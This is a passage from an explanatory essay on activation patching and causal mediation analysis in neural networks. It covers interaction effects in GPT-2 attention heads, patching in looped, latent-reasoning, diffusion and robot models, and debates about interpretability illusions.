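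interaction = [Y(clean) − Y(clean, m corrupted)] − [Y(corrupted, m clean) − Y(corrupted)]
= (6 − 1) − (2 − 0)
= 3

The first bracket is the natural indirect effect and the second is the pure indirect effect. Moving the second bracket to the other side gives

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

This holds in any network, because the derivation requires no assumptions about how y depends on m and b. It also splits the total effect of 6 into a pure indirect effect of 2, a pure direct effect of 1 and an interaction of 3. The interaction comes from m and b together, but noising includes it in the measured effect of whichever component the researcher patches. Noising b lowers y from 6 to 2, so its noising effect is 4, while that of m is 5. These add up to 9, which is more than the total effect of 6.

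Heimersheim and Nanda used logic gates to explain the gap. The interaction is +1 for an input to an AND gate and −1 for an input to an OR gate. Most interactions in a real network lie between these extremes.

### Why every component has the problem

In 2005, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl described the structure behind this, the "recanting witness", a variable that lies both on the path through the mediator and on a path around it. To isolate the path through the mediator, an experiment would have to give this variable its clean value on one path and its corrupted value on the other in the same run. Standard experiments give a variable only one value at a time, so they cannot recover the effect along the path through the mediator.

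In a transformer, the residual stream just before an attention head is a recanting witness, because the head reads the stream and the skip connection carries the same stream past the head. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the design guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator, since every component reads from the stream and adds its result back. The other heads in the same layer provide further routes around the head.

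Activation patching mixes two inputs in one run. The researcher replaces a head's output with its output on another input, while the residual stream still carries information from the original input around the head. In noising, the original input is clean and the replacement comes from a corrupted input. Denoising reverses the two.

Bypasses existed before residual streams. In VGG, the other filters in a layer provide a bypass around any single filter, and b was a bypass in the original toy network. But a researcher can block every route in VGG by patching the whole layer, which makes the interaction zero. In a residual network, the stream still carries information past a layer even when everything the layer computes is patched. Replacing the stream itself at every position would block all the routes, but would not show which component had produced the effect.

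### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the naming task. The corrupted prompt in each pair has three unrelated names. Each effect is a change in the difference between the two names' logits. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Natural indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
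|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |

Restoring L9H9 alone in the corrupted run has the largest effect of any head, but corrupting it alone in the clean run barely reduces performance. Even more strangely, L9H6 is the second most helpful head by denoising and the third most harmful by noising, although Wang and colleagues found that it copies the right name.

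L8H6 and L5H5 have the opposite pattern. They help other heads avoid the repeated name, so they matter only when the rest of that mechanism is active. The corrupted run has no repeated name, and restoring either head alone does almost nothing.

Neither measure recovers the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Nine of the circuit's 26 heads detect the repetition or support that detection. Noising ranks all nine in its top 26, while denoising includes only L5H5. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising.

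The rankings disagree much more for some tasks and corrupted prompts than for others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Change made to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
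| Naming | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A small change of wording | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Naming | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Naming | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

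The choice of direction barely affects which heads a researcher would report at 0.996, but it largely determines which heads look important at 0.15.

### Why similar prompts hide the interaction

In the extended toy network, the interaction equals 3 × (change in m) × (change in b). If the corrupted input is 0.5 instead of 0, both changes are half as large, so the interaction falls from 3 to 0.75. The pure indirect effect falls only from 2 to 1.75. The interaction's share of the total effect drops from half to a fifth.

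Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

size of interaction ≤ change in component × change in bypass × greatest curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the output's slope changes as the stream moves between its values in the four runs. If later layers only compute a weighted sum, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction, however different the prompts are. Otherwise, similar prompts keep the first two factors small. This explains why Vig and colleagues, who had assumed there was no interaction, found in an early test that each attention head's two effects were almost equal on one set of sentences where they changed a single pronoun.

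Using more similar prompts everywhere would change what the experiment can detect, so it would not solve the problem. Swapping the two names still leaves one of them repeated, and all four induction heads then rank outside the top 26 under noising, including L5H5, which ranked second with unrelated names.

The same result casts doubt on a common way of testing interpretability methods. The tool Tracr turns short programs into transformers whose mechanisms are known because the programmer wrote them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such programs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the stream, so the effects of different components usually just add. A method could therefore find the right components in these networks and still misrank the components of a trained one.

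### Reporting the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction alongside the pure indirect effect instead of subtracting it. Ranking by the pure effect would miss heads such as L8H6, whose contribution depends on other heads. A complete account of these dependencies would require testing combinations of components, and 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets. By contrast, once a researcher has noised a component, reporting its interaction takes only one more patched run for each pair of prompts.

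Epidemiologists treat interactions as findings in their own right. In a study of stomach infections that Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite, drinking alcohol was associated with more infection in younger people and less in older people, a reversal that a single average would hide.

Groups of heads in GPT-2 small show a similar reversal. Ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so no single score can describe their importance in both cases.

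Patching components one at a time can also underestimate the combined effect of a pair. On the later-year task, ablating one early MLP reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating another reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This suggests that their functions overlap, so each matters more once the other is gone.

The sign of a head's interaction is a weaker clue to its role. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, as we would expect if they could replace the name movers. Yet three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2, whose interaction is only −0.07, does compensate, and its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. A head's interaction measures how much the head depends on the rest of the network as a whole, so it cannot show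 which other heads the head depends on. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating them in groups, which nobody has done for most tasks and models.

### A working procedure with the wrong interpretation

Activation patching ran on all these networks without modification, and its measurements were correct. The mistake was to interpret the result of noising as the effect that passes through one component. More access would not have corrected this, since researchers could already read and overwrite every activation. The causal-theory explanation predicts this kind of failure. The interventions met Woodward's conditions, but researchers also assumed that a component's effect is the same whatever the bypass carries. Interventionists don't make that assumption, because they define effects relative to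 background circumstances.

Most of the diagnosis also came from existing causal theory. Robins and Greenland had distinguished the two indirect effects in 1992, the recanting witness dates from 2005, and the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published the split into direct, indirect and interactive effects in 2013. Vaidvanathan and colleagues had to show that transformers meet the conditions and work out how large the interaction could be. Researchers could identify an error in the study of attention heads using definitions written for studying patients, which is good evidence for the logical claim.

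The dates support the historical claim less well. Researchers imported mediation analysis in 2020. The decomposition that would have warned them about noising was already seven years old, but they did not import it for another six years. In the meantime, Heimersheim and Nanda found the discrepancy through practical experience, but without the formal theory they could not say how large it would be or when it would vanish.

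Nobody has systematically tested how large these interactions are outside transformers. They probably matter in Mamba because of its gate. Sharma and colleagues denoised Mamba while Ensign and Garriga-Alonso noised it, so the direction of patching could explain some of the differences between their results.

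## What did looped, latent-reasoning and robot models require?

In the transformers and Mamba models described so far, each component has one activation at each position in the prompt, so a layer and a position are enough to identify a variable. Some newer models run the same weights many times before they answer, and others start from random noise and refine it into an output over many steps. In these models, "the activation of layer 2" at one position can refer to dozens of values.

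Suppose a network sets m to x and then replaces m with 2m + 1 three times. In the clean run, x is 1 and m becomes 3, 7 and then 15. In the corrupted run, x is 0 and m becomes 1, 3 and then 7. The instruction "patch m with its clean value" is ambiguous because m has a different clean value after each pass. Replacing the last corrupted value with 15, the clean value from the same pass, fully restores the output. Replacing it with 3, the clean value from the first pass, lowers the output from 7 to 3, which is a normalised effect of −0.5.

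Each pass needs its own variable, m₁, m₂ and m₃, as with the hidden state of a recurrent network. An intervention on m₂ then leaves m₁ unchanged. Ablating a neuron through its weights, as Meyes and colleagues did, can't isolate one pass because changing the weights alters every pass.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same stack of layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation on longer problems without more weights. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations. In everyday terms, the input might be "Ann, employer, landlord", and the answer would be the landlord of Ann's employer. Training used chains of up to 11 relations, and the tests included longer ones.

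To specify a patch in these models, researchers have to name the example, the token position, the pass and the site within the stack. The new activation can come from a different example, position or pass. Researchers also have to decide how long the patch lasts, because the next pass will recompute the state.

One of the two models kept the current entity at the position where it would give its answer, and selected one relation per pass. At pass 5, it normally applied the sixth relation. Liang and colleagues replaced the sixth relation's state with the state the same token had one to four passes later, after the model had used that relation. In all 58 examples they scored, the model skipped the sixth relation and applied the seventh. Restoring the fifth relation's earlier state made the model apply that relation again, also in all 58. A state from four passes later still made the model skip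 only one relation, so the state seems to mark the relation as used rather than record how many passes have gone by.

They replaced the state at the answer position with the state from another example at the same pass. If this state holds the current entity, the model should apply the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. The result is usually the wrong answer for both examples. Simply damaging the state would make the original answer less likely, but would be unlikely to produce this particular alternative. They scored only examples where the predicted answer differed from the original one. The model gave the predicted answer every time at the fifth relation and 95.2 percent of the time at the fourteenth, which is beyond the training range.

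The second model passed its intermediate results along the sequence, so the researchers could test the effect of copying the state for the second entity in the chain to position 12. At position 13, the model then gave a probability of up to 0.336 to the entity produced by applying the thirteenth relation to that second entity, and only 0.037 to the entity that had followed it in the original chain.

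Liang and colleagues warn that replacing a whole residual state can change several properties at once. In one control, they replaced the state at position 12 with one from a different chain that had reached the same entity. The probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.745 to 0.344, although it should not have changed if the state held only the entity. A state with a different entity lowered the probability to 0.038, so more than half of that drop occurred even when the entity stayed the same.

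Another property is whether the model can still use the state. Five passes after the second model computed an entity, the logit lens still identified it 96.9 percent of the time. But transplanting this older state gave a score of only 0.038 for the next step, compared with 0.650 for a fresh one. Adding a vector based on the average difference between fresh and old states raised the score to 0.698. A researcher who only read the activations would have concluded that the old state was as good as the new one.

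Access to activations made all these swaps possible, but it did not determine which swap would answer which question. Liang and colleagues derived their predicted answers from a simple causal model of the task, as in an interchange intervention. Their use of a causal model supports the logical claim more than the historical one, because they cite earlier patching studies but not Pearl or the theory of causal abstraction.

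### Reasoning without written steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. CODI trains a model to replace these steps with a short series of vectors, called latent thoughts, which people can't read directly. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used CODI to train a small transformer on arithmetic. At each step, the model must multiply its running result by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16.

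The model reads the inputs, produces six latent thoughts, and then answers, so a layer and a position within one of these three phases identify each site. With three inputs, there are 12 positions and four depths, which gave Liang and Pan 48 sites to patch for every corrupted example.

They corrupted one input at a time and patched in clean activations. When they corrupted the second input, patching the marker just before the latent thoughts could fully restore accuracy. Patching the first latent thought restored about 80 percent of it and patching the second about 70 percent, but patching later ones had no effect. When they corrupted the last input, patching the latent thoughts had no effect, but patching the position just before the answer could fully restore accuracy. They conclude that the latent thoughts compute the intermediate result and that the last input takes a separate route to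 the answer.

They also swapped states between pairs of prompts that had the same last input but different intermediate results.

| Where they swapped the state | Answer changed (%) | Answer changed to the other prompt's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent thoughts | 98.7 | 90.1 |
| First latent thought | 97.5 | 80.1 |
| Second latent thought | 91.0 | 71.5 |

The difference between the two columns is the share of examples in which the swap changed the answer to one the causal account did not predict. For the second latent thought, this was about a fifth of all examples. A test for any change in the answer would have counted these as successes.

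The intermediate result remained readable in all six latent thoughts, although patching the later ones restored nothing. The later thoughts may matter more than the patching results suggest, so this may not be another case of information that the network stores but does not use. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read only the fourth latent thought, and none of the others or the markers around them, the model still got 80 percent of the answers right. Several latent thoughts probably carry the same result, so restoring one late copy leaves the corrupted earlier copies in place.

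Sometimes there is no intermediate variable to patch. On chains of four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so such a step erases most of the earlier information, and the model often doesn't need the full history. When the divisor was 41, a prime number, no step erased anything, accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. Liang and colleagues also found looped transformers that answered long chains correctly even though some intermediate results weren't readable. In such cases, a researcher can have access to every activation and a sound causal model of the task and still be wrong about how the network solves it.

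Knowing the program's execution order was enough to decide how to index the sites, which fits the access explanation. Choosing pairs with the same last input required causal reasoning, because the swap had to change one cause of the answer while keeping the other fixed.

### Image generators that work in steps

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and runs the same network many times, removing some of the noise at each step. A text encoder converts the caption into numbers that guide every step. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, an early image diffusion model. They added noise to the embedding of a key phrase in the caption, such as "Van Gogh", and then restored one layer's clean activations. When that layer was in the denoising network, they restored it at every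 step, so their results show which of the network's layers mattered but not at which steps.

They also needed a new outcome measure because a picture, unlike a next-word prediction, has no single correct answer. They used CLIP-Score, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, and set the threshold for counting a layer as important by asking people to judge a small sample of pictures. In the network that removes the noise, the important layers were spread out and differed between styles, objects, colours and actions. The text encoder had only one important site, the first attention layer at the last token of the key phrase. Editing that layer could remove an artist's style in under a second, while the same edit to other encoder layers failed.

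This finding did not hold for later models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the tracing on SD-XL and DeepFloyd in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) and found no single important site in their text encoders. In the network that removes the noise, only about 5 percent of SD-XL's layers had an effect, and no layer in DeepFloyd had a strong one. The single site appeared only in models that used one CLIP text encoder by itself. SD-XL combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses a different type, T5.

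The causal graph suggests a reason for the result in SD-XL. Restoring a layer in one text encoder leaves the other encoder's output corrupted, so denoising one layer at a time could miss both encoders, just as it misses both inputs to an AND gate. Restoring both encoders together would test this explanation. It can't apply to DeepFloyd, which has only one text encoder.

The tracing may still have measured the effects correctly. What failed to carry over was the finding that knowledge sits in one place.

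To find smaller sets of layers, Basu and colleagues changed the intervention. Their method, LocoGen, gives a few neighbouring layers a different caption from the rest, such as "a painting" without the artist's name. If the artist's style disappears, those layers were bringing it into the picture. In SD-XL, three of the 70 layers that receive the caption were enough to control style, and five were enough to control objects. Basu and colleagues call the effect of changing the caption in these layers direct, unlike the indirect effects measured by causal tracing. But the altered layers still affect the picture through later layers, so it is closer to one of Pearl's path-specific effects.

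Basu and colleagues used mediation analysis to describe the change, but they judged the new method mainly by whether it found a small set of layers. LocoGen is designed to find one, because it widens the group of layers until the effect passes a threshold. Even then, the location in DeepFloyd varied with the prompt. Facts about the British monarch depended on layers starting at layer 6, and facts about the US president on layers starting at layer 12.

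Later work has moved to diffusion models built from transformers. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that one method for locating knowledge works across several of them. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits at chosen steps, which requires matching steps between models. Three of its models produce a picture in 4, 40 and 50 steps respectively, so step 3 is the last step in the first model but an early one in the others. *DifFRACT* therefore compares steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the fastest model with steps 0, 19, 33 and 42 in the slowest.

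Diffusion language models, which the knowledge-editing study described earlier has already patched, raise the same issue because they also work in several steps.

### Robots and shared randomness

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. A large vision-language model, the backbone, processes these inputs. A smaller network, the action expert, then uses information from the backbone to turn random numbers, in several steps, into a short sequence of movements. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports more than 775,000 patching interventions on three such models, MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5.

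The researchers patched activations at the interface between the backbone and the action expert, and within the backbone. At the interface, they changed what one block of the action expert read from the backbone without changing the backbone's computation, much as edge patching changes what one layer receives from another. In the backbone, they changed the residual stream and let the effect pass through all later layers.

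These robot models can produce a different movement on each run because the random numbers change. If the original and patched runs used different numbers, a difference between their movements could come from the patch or from chance. The researchers therefore used the same random numbers in both runs and repeated each backbone comparison with eight sets of numbers. Pearl's definition of a counterfactual also requires the error terms to keep their values while the intervention changes one variable. Nobody knows these values for a patient, but a researcher with access to a robot model can set them. Programmers also reuse random numbers simply to make results repeatable, so this choice fits both explanations.

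The outcome is a path through space. The researchers calculated where the predicted movements would take the robot's hand and compared three paths: the original one, the patched one, and a reference path from asking for the other object in the same scene. They defined the shift as

E = (patched − original) · (reference − original) / |reference − original|²

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Suppose the original path ends at (0, 0), the reference path ends at (10, 0), and the patched path ends at (6, 3), in centimetres. For these endpoints alone, E is 60/100, or 0.6. E extends the normalised indirect effect to several dimensions. It ignores the 3 centimetres of sideways movement, so the researchers also measured how far the hand moved in any direction, and found the strongest effects in the same layers.

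A change in the robot's target still does not show what information the patch carried. To identify that information, the researchers wrote a small causal model with three variables: the layout of the scene, the requested object, and the target location, which depends on the other two. They then compared runs in three ways. Suppose that in the original run the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the apple is the requested object.

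| Run that supplies the activation | If the patch carries the layout | If it carries the requested object | If it carries the target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, asks for the banana | Reaches right | Reaches right | Reaches left |
| Same scene, asks for the banana | Reaches left | Reaches right | Reaches right |
| Objects swapped, asks for the apple | Reaches right | Reaches left | Reaches right |

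The three comparisons together can distinguish the kinds of information because each kind produces a different pattern. Early image tokens carried the layout, the early activation of the object's name carried the requested object, and later text tokens carried the location. In π0.5, image tokens also came to carry the location, because its design lets them receive information from the instruction.

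Patching the action expert's inputs from a narrow band of layers produced most of the effect. In MolmoBot, patching what it read from layer 24 produced more than half of the full shift, and patching three neighbouring layers produced close to 70 percent. In the first comparison, where the target location stays on the left, patching the interface shifted the path by at most 0.022, which suggests that the interface carries the location. But these patches replaced every token at once, so they could have produced the same result by moving the layout and the requested object together. The researchers therefore also patched smaller groups of tokens in the backbone at the same layers. The shift in the first comparison was still no more than 0.05, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 in the other two.

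They then tested the finding without patching. MolmoBot's action expert normally reads from all 36 layers of the backbone. A version they trained to read from only three layers succeeded in 46.7 percent of 3,000 simulated attempts, compared with 46.9 percent for the original, and used a third less computation. When they adapted the original model to read from a single layer, it succeeded 44.5 percent of the time with layer 24 but only 17.8 percent with layer 12. This is good evidence that patching found layers the robot can rely on for a whole task. The other layers may still contribute in the original model, since patching all the layers except the strongest had an appreciable effect.

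The patching experiments intervened only at the first moment of a task, when both objects were visible and the robot was always in the same position. Once the robot has moved differently in two runs, their inputs differ in many ways, which makes a clean comparison much harder. The experiments also covered only 13 pairs of objects, each with two possible locations.

The robot study is the clearest case of causal theory guiding the design. The researchers cite Geiger and colleagues, and the three comparisons follow from the equations of their causal model. The researchers needed access to obtain the activations and control the random numbers, but access alone could not have shown them that one comparison was too few.

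Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured a different outcome, which was how far the model's prediction was from a recorded movement. They did not run the robot. They studied the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, and corrupted the instruction in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions, naming objects that were not in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

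Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in both models' early layers under attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as much as using a synonym. The finding that the object's name can redirect π0.5 is consistent with this, because the other object was always present in that experiment. A robot that can't find the named object may rely on what it sees.

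To check the gradient estimates, Wulff and Cangelosi also patched some of the layers directly. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. For reversed directions, several of π0.5's layers had strongly negative effects that attribution patching had estimated as close to zero. Checking the approximation only on GR00T would not have revealed that it fails on π0.5.

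Wulff and Cangelosi's outcome measure also limits what even exact patching can show, because they compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the model correctly moves right, its error goes up, just as it would if the new instruction had merely confused it. As they acknowledge, their results show that language influences the movement, but not that the model understands the instruction. To show understanding, they would need a reference movement for the changed instruction. The other robot study got one by asking for the other object in the same scene.

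## Does causal theory guarantee that a result means the same in a new architecture?

An indirect effect has the same definition in GPT-2, Mamba and a robot model. The strongest form of the logical claim is that similar measurements in two architectures should therefore support the same conclusion about both.

Joshi and colleagues strongly advocate causal theory, but their position gives this stronger version little support. They want researchers to name the estimand of every claim, which is the exact quantity they are trying to measure, and its intervention class, the set of changes to the network that define this quantity. They also want researchers to state the equivalence class, the set of explanations that the experiment can't distinguish. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, so they are equivalent for anyone without a magnet.

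A quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence gives it the same value. A component's pure indirect effect on a set of prompts is identifiable because a researcher can compute it exactly. The mechanism behind a behaviour usually isn't identifiable, because other components may have equally large effects, as Jiang and Zhang found with two sets of heads in Mamba-2. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half the claims as stronger than the method supports. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, such as the word "encodes", more than the findings themselves.

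They also argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone with access to a network can rerun it with a certain neuron set to 0 and see what changes, but claims about concepts are harder to check. Rerunning the network can't show what would have happened if the model had not represented a request as harmful unless we know which activations make up that representation.

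Some researchers reply that a method needs no such justification if it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that fit the first task but fail on the others.

### What two settings must share

Transportability, a theory that Elias Bareinboim and Pearl developed, specifies when a causal result from one setting holds in another. Suppose a trial in one city finds that a drug shortens an illness by 2 days in younger patients and by 10 days in older ones. Half of the patients are older, so the average effect is 6 days. In a second city, only a fifth of the patients are older. If the drug works equally well within each age group in both cities, its average effect in the second city is

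0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 days

This prediction requires no second trial, but it assumes that the cities differ only in their mix of ages. Bareinboim and Pearl make such assumptions explicit by drawing a causal graph and marking every variable whose mechanism may differ between the settings. Here only age has a mark. If a different strain of the illness were circulating in the second city, recovery would also need a mark, and reweighting the first trial's results could give the wrong answer.

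The weights stay fixed within one network, so a researcher who has measured a component's average effect on each of several kinds of prompt can predict its average effect on a new mixture of them. Between GPT-2 and Mamba, the researcher would have to mark nearly every variable as one that may differ, and many variables in one have no counterpart in the other. An experiment on GPT-2 therefore supports conclusions about Mamba only if the researcher can defend an assumption about what the two share. Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that left-to-right prediction produces the early site is one such assumption.

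Doctors need transportability because they can't run a trial in every city. A researcher with access to Mamba's activations can patch Mamba directly, so the theory has had little practical use here. Joshi and colleagues suggest applying it to model editing. They attribute failed edits to unexamined assumptions about transport, but leave open whether the theory could predict in advance which prompts an edit will work on.

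Repeating the experiment in the new architecture shows how large the effect is there, but the number may still not support the same interpretation.

### Activations that the network never produces

Patching part of an activation vector combines numbers from two inputs, and the network may never produce that combination by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is almost unavoidable. In its simplest case, a layer has two activations, and the pairs of values that the network produces fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it lies 1.41 from the centre. The same eventually happens with every shape except a box whose sides are parallel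 to the axes.

Grant and colleagues also tested three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. Replacing a whole vector with one from another input avoids this problem at the patched site, but later layers may still receive an unnatural mixture of the two inputs.

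Such a divergence can be harmless. For example, moving the activations along a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

They give an example in which a network chooses class A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes a + b − c − d and is active only if the result is positive. Natural inputs of class A have the values (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), so the third unit is always at 0 and one of the other two is active. The researcher takes a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to get (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now chooses A, as the researcher hoped, but only because the third unit is active, which never happens with natural inputs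 of class A.

A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the network normally chooses a third class, C, only when a context value reaches 1. After the patch, it chooses C at any value above 0.75, so a researcher who tested only lower values would not see the problem.

This patch meets Woodward's conditions, which place no limit on the inserted value, and it did cause the network to choose A. But to conclude that the network normally chooses A by the same route, one must also assume that the computation after the patch occurs in natural runs. Whether it does depends on the network.

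Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence by training the intervention to produce vectors close to natural vectors that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, they could do this without losing accuracy. In a small artificial task, interventions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. However, they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

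### Testing the detectors

Nobody knows which successful patches in an ordinary model use a hidden pathway. So Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted pathways off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

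Liu and Chen used this record to score possible detectors on more than 1.4 million interventions. An obvious detector measures how far the patched activation is from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Patches that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded genuinely. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can succeed through a pathway that favours the intended answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change.

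Their own detector reruns the patched network while keeping each MLP neuron downstream of the patch within the range of values it takes in natural runs that give the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

| Kind of planted pathway | Score of the range test |
|---|---|
| Pushes individual neurons outside their natural range | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Keeps every neuron in range but combines their values unnaturally, three larger models | 0.39 to 0.70 |
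| The same, GPT-2 small | 0.54 and 0.94 on the two tasks |

A refined version compares combinations of neuron values with natural ones. It raised the scores for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on one of Qwen's two tasks, but the score on Qwen's other task was only 0.48. So the most informative kind of hidden pathway is still hard to detect, even in transformers.

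### A direction that works for the wrong reason

The danger is greater when a researcher trains a computer to find the part of an activation to patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why with a network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second, h₂, would affect the output but is 0 for every input, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input's value to the output. We can patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), and its part along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input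 of 5, even though the patch didn't change h₃.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the naming task. They used distributed alignment search to train one direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
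|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it weakened that answer considerably. Most of the direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of it that has no effect through the MLP's output weights. The residual stream had no exactly disconnected part to remove, so they removed the part of its direction that the name mover heads don't read, and the effect hardly changed.

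Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. GPT-2 small's MLP layers have 3,072 hidden activations but output only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations don't affect the layer's output. Many disconnected directions could therefore vary with the input. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They also found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

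The residual stream is less vulnerable because everything written at a position passes through it. But Mamba's blocks have a weakness like the MLP's. W_o halves the width of the vector it receives, so at least half of that vector's dimensions don't affect its output. A researcher who trained a direction in that vector's space could run into the same problem.

### Is it an illusion, and how common is it?

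Several inventors of distributed alignment search disagree with this account. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions will be common, but regard them as a fact about the geometry of activations, not an illusion. They also argue that the test can reject good explanations. In the copying network, for example, h₃ is obviously the right direction, but when they removed the part of it that the output weights ignore, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8.

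That figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not restore the length before patching. With the length restored, the output returns to 5, but the suspect direction then also gives 5, because what remains of the two directions is the same. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test but not their exact calculation. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the three hidden numbers can make the suspect direction the natural one.

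The two teams also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the model's preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

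Liu and Chen's experiments show that training can find hidden pathways when they exist. They trained distributed alignment search on the pronoun task in models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, and 81 to 100 percent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent.

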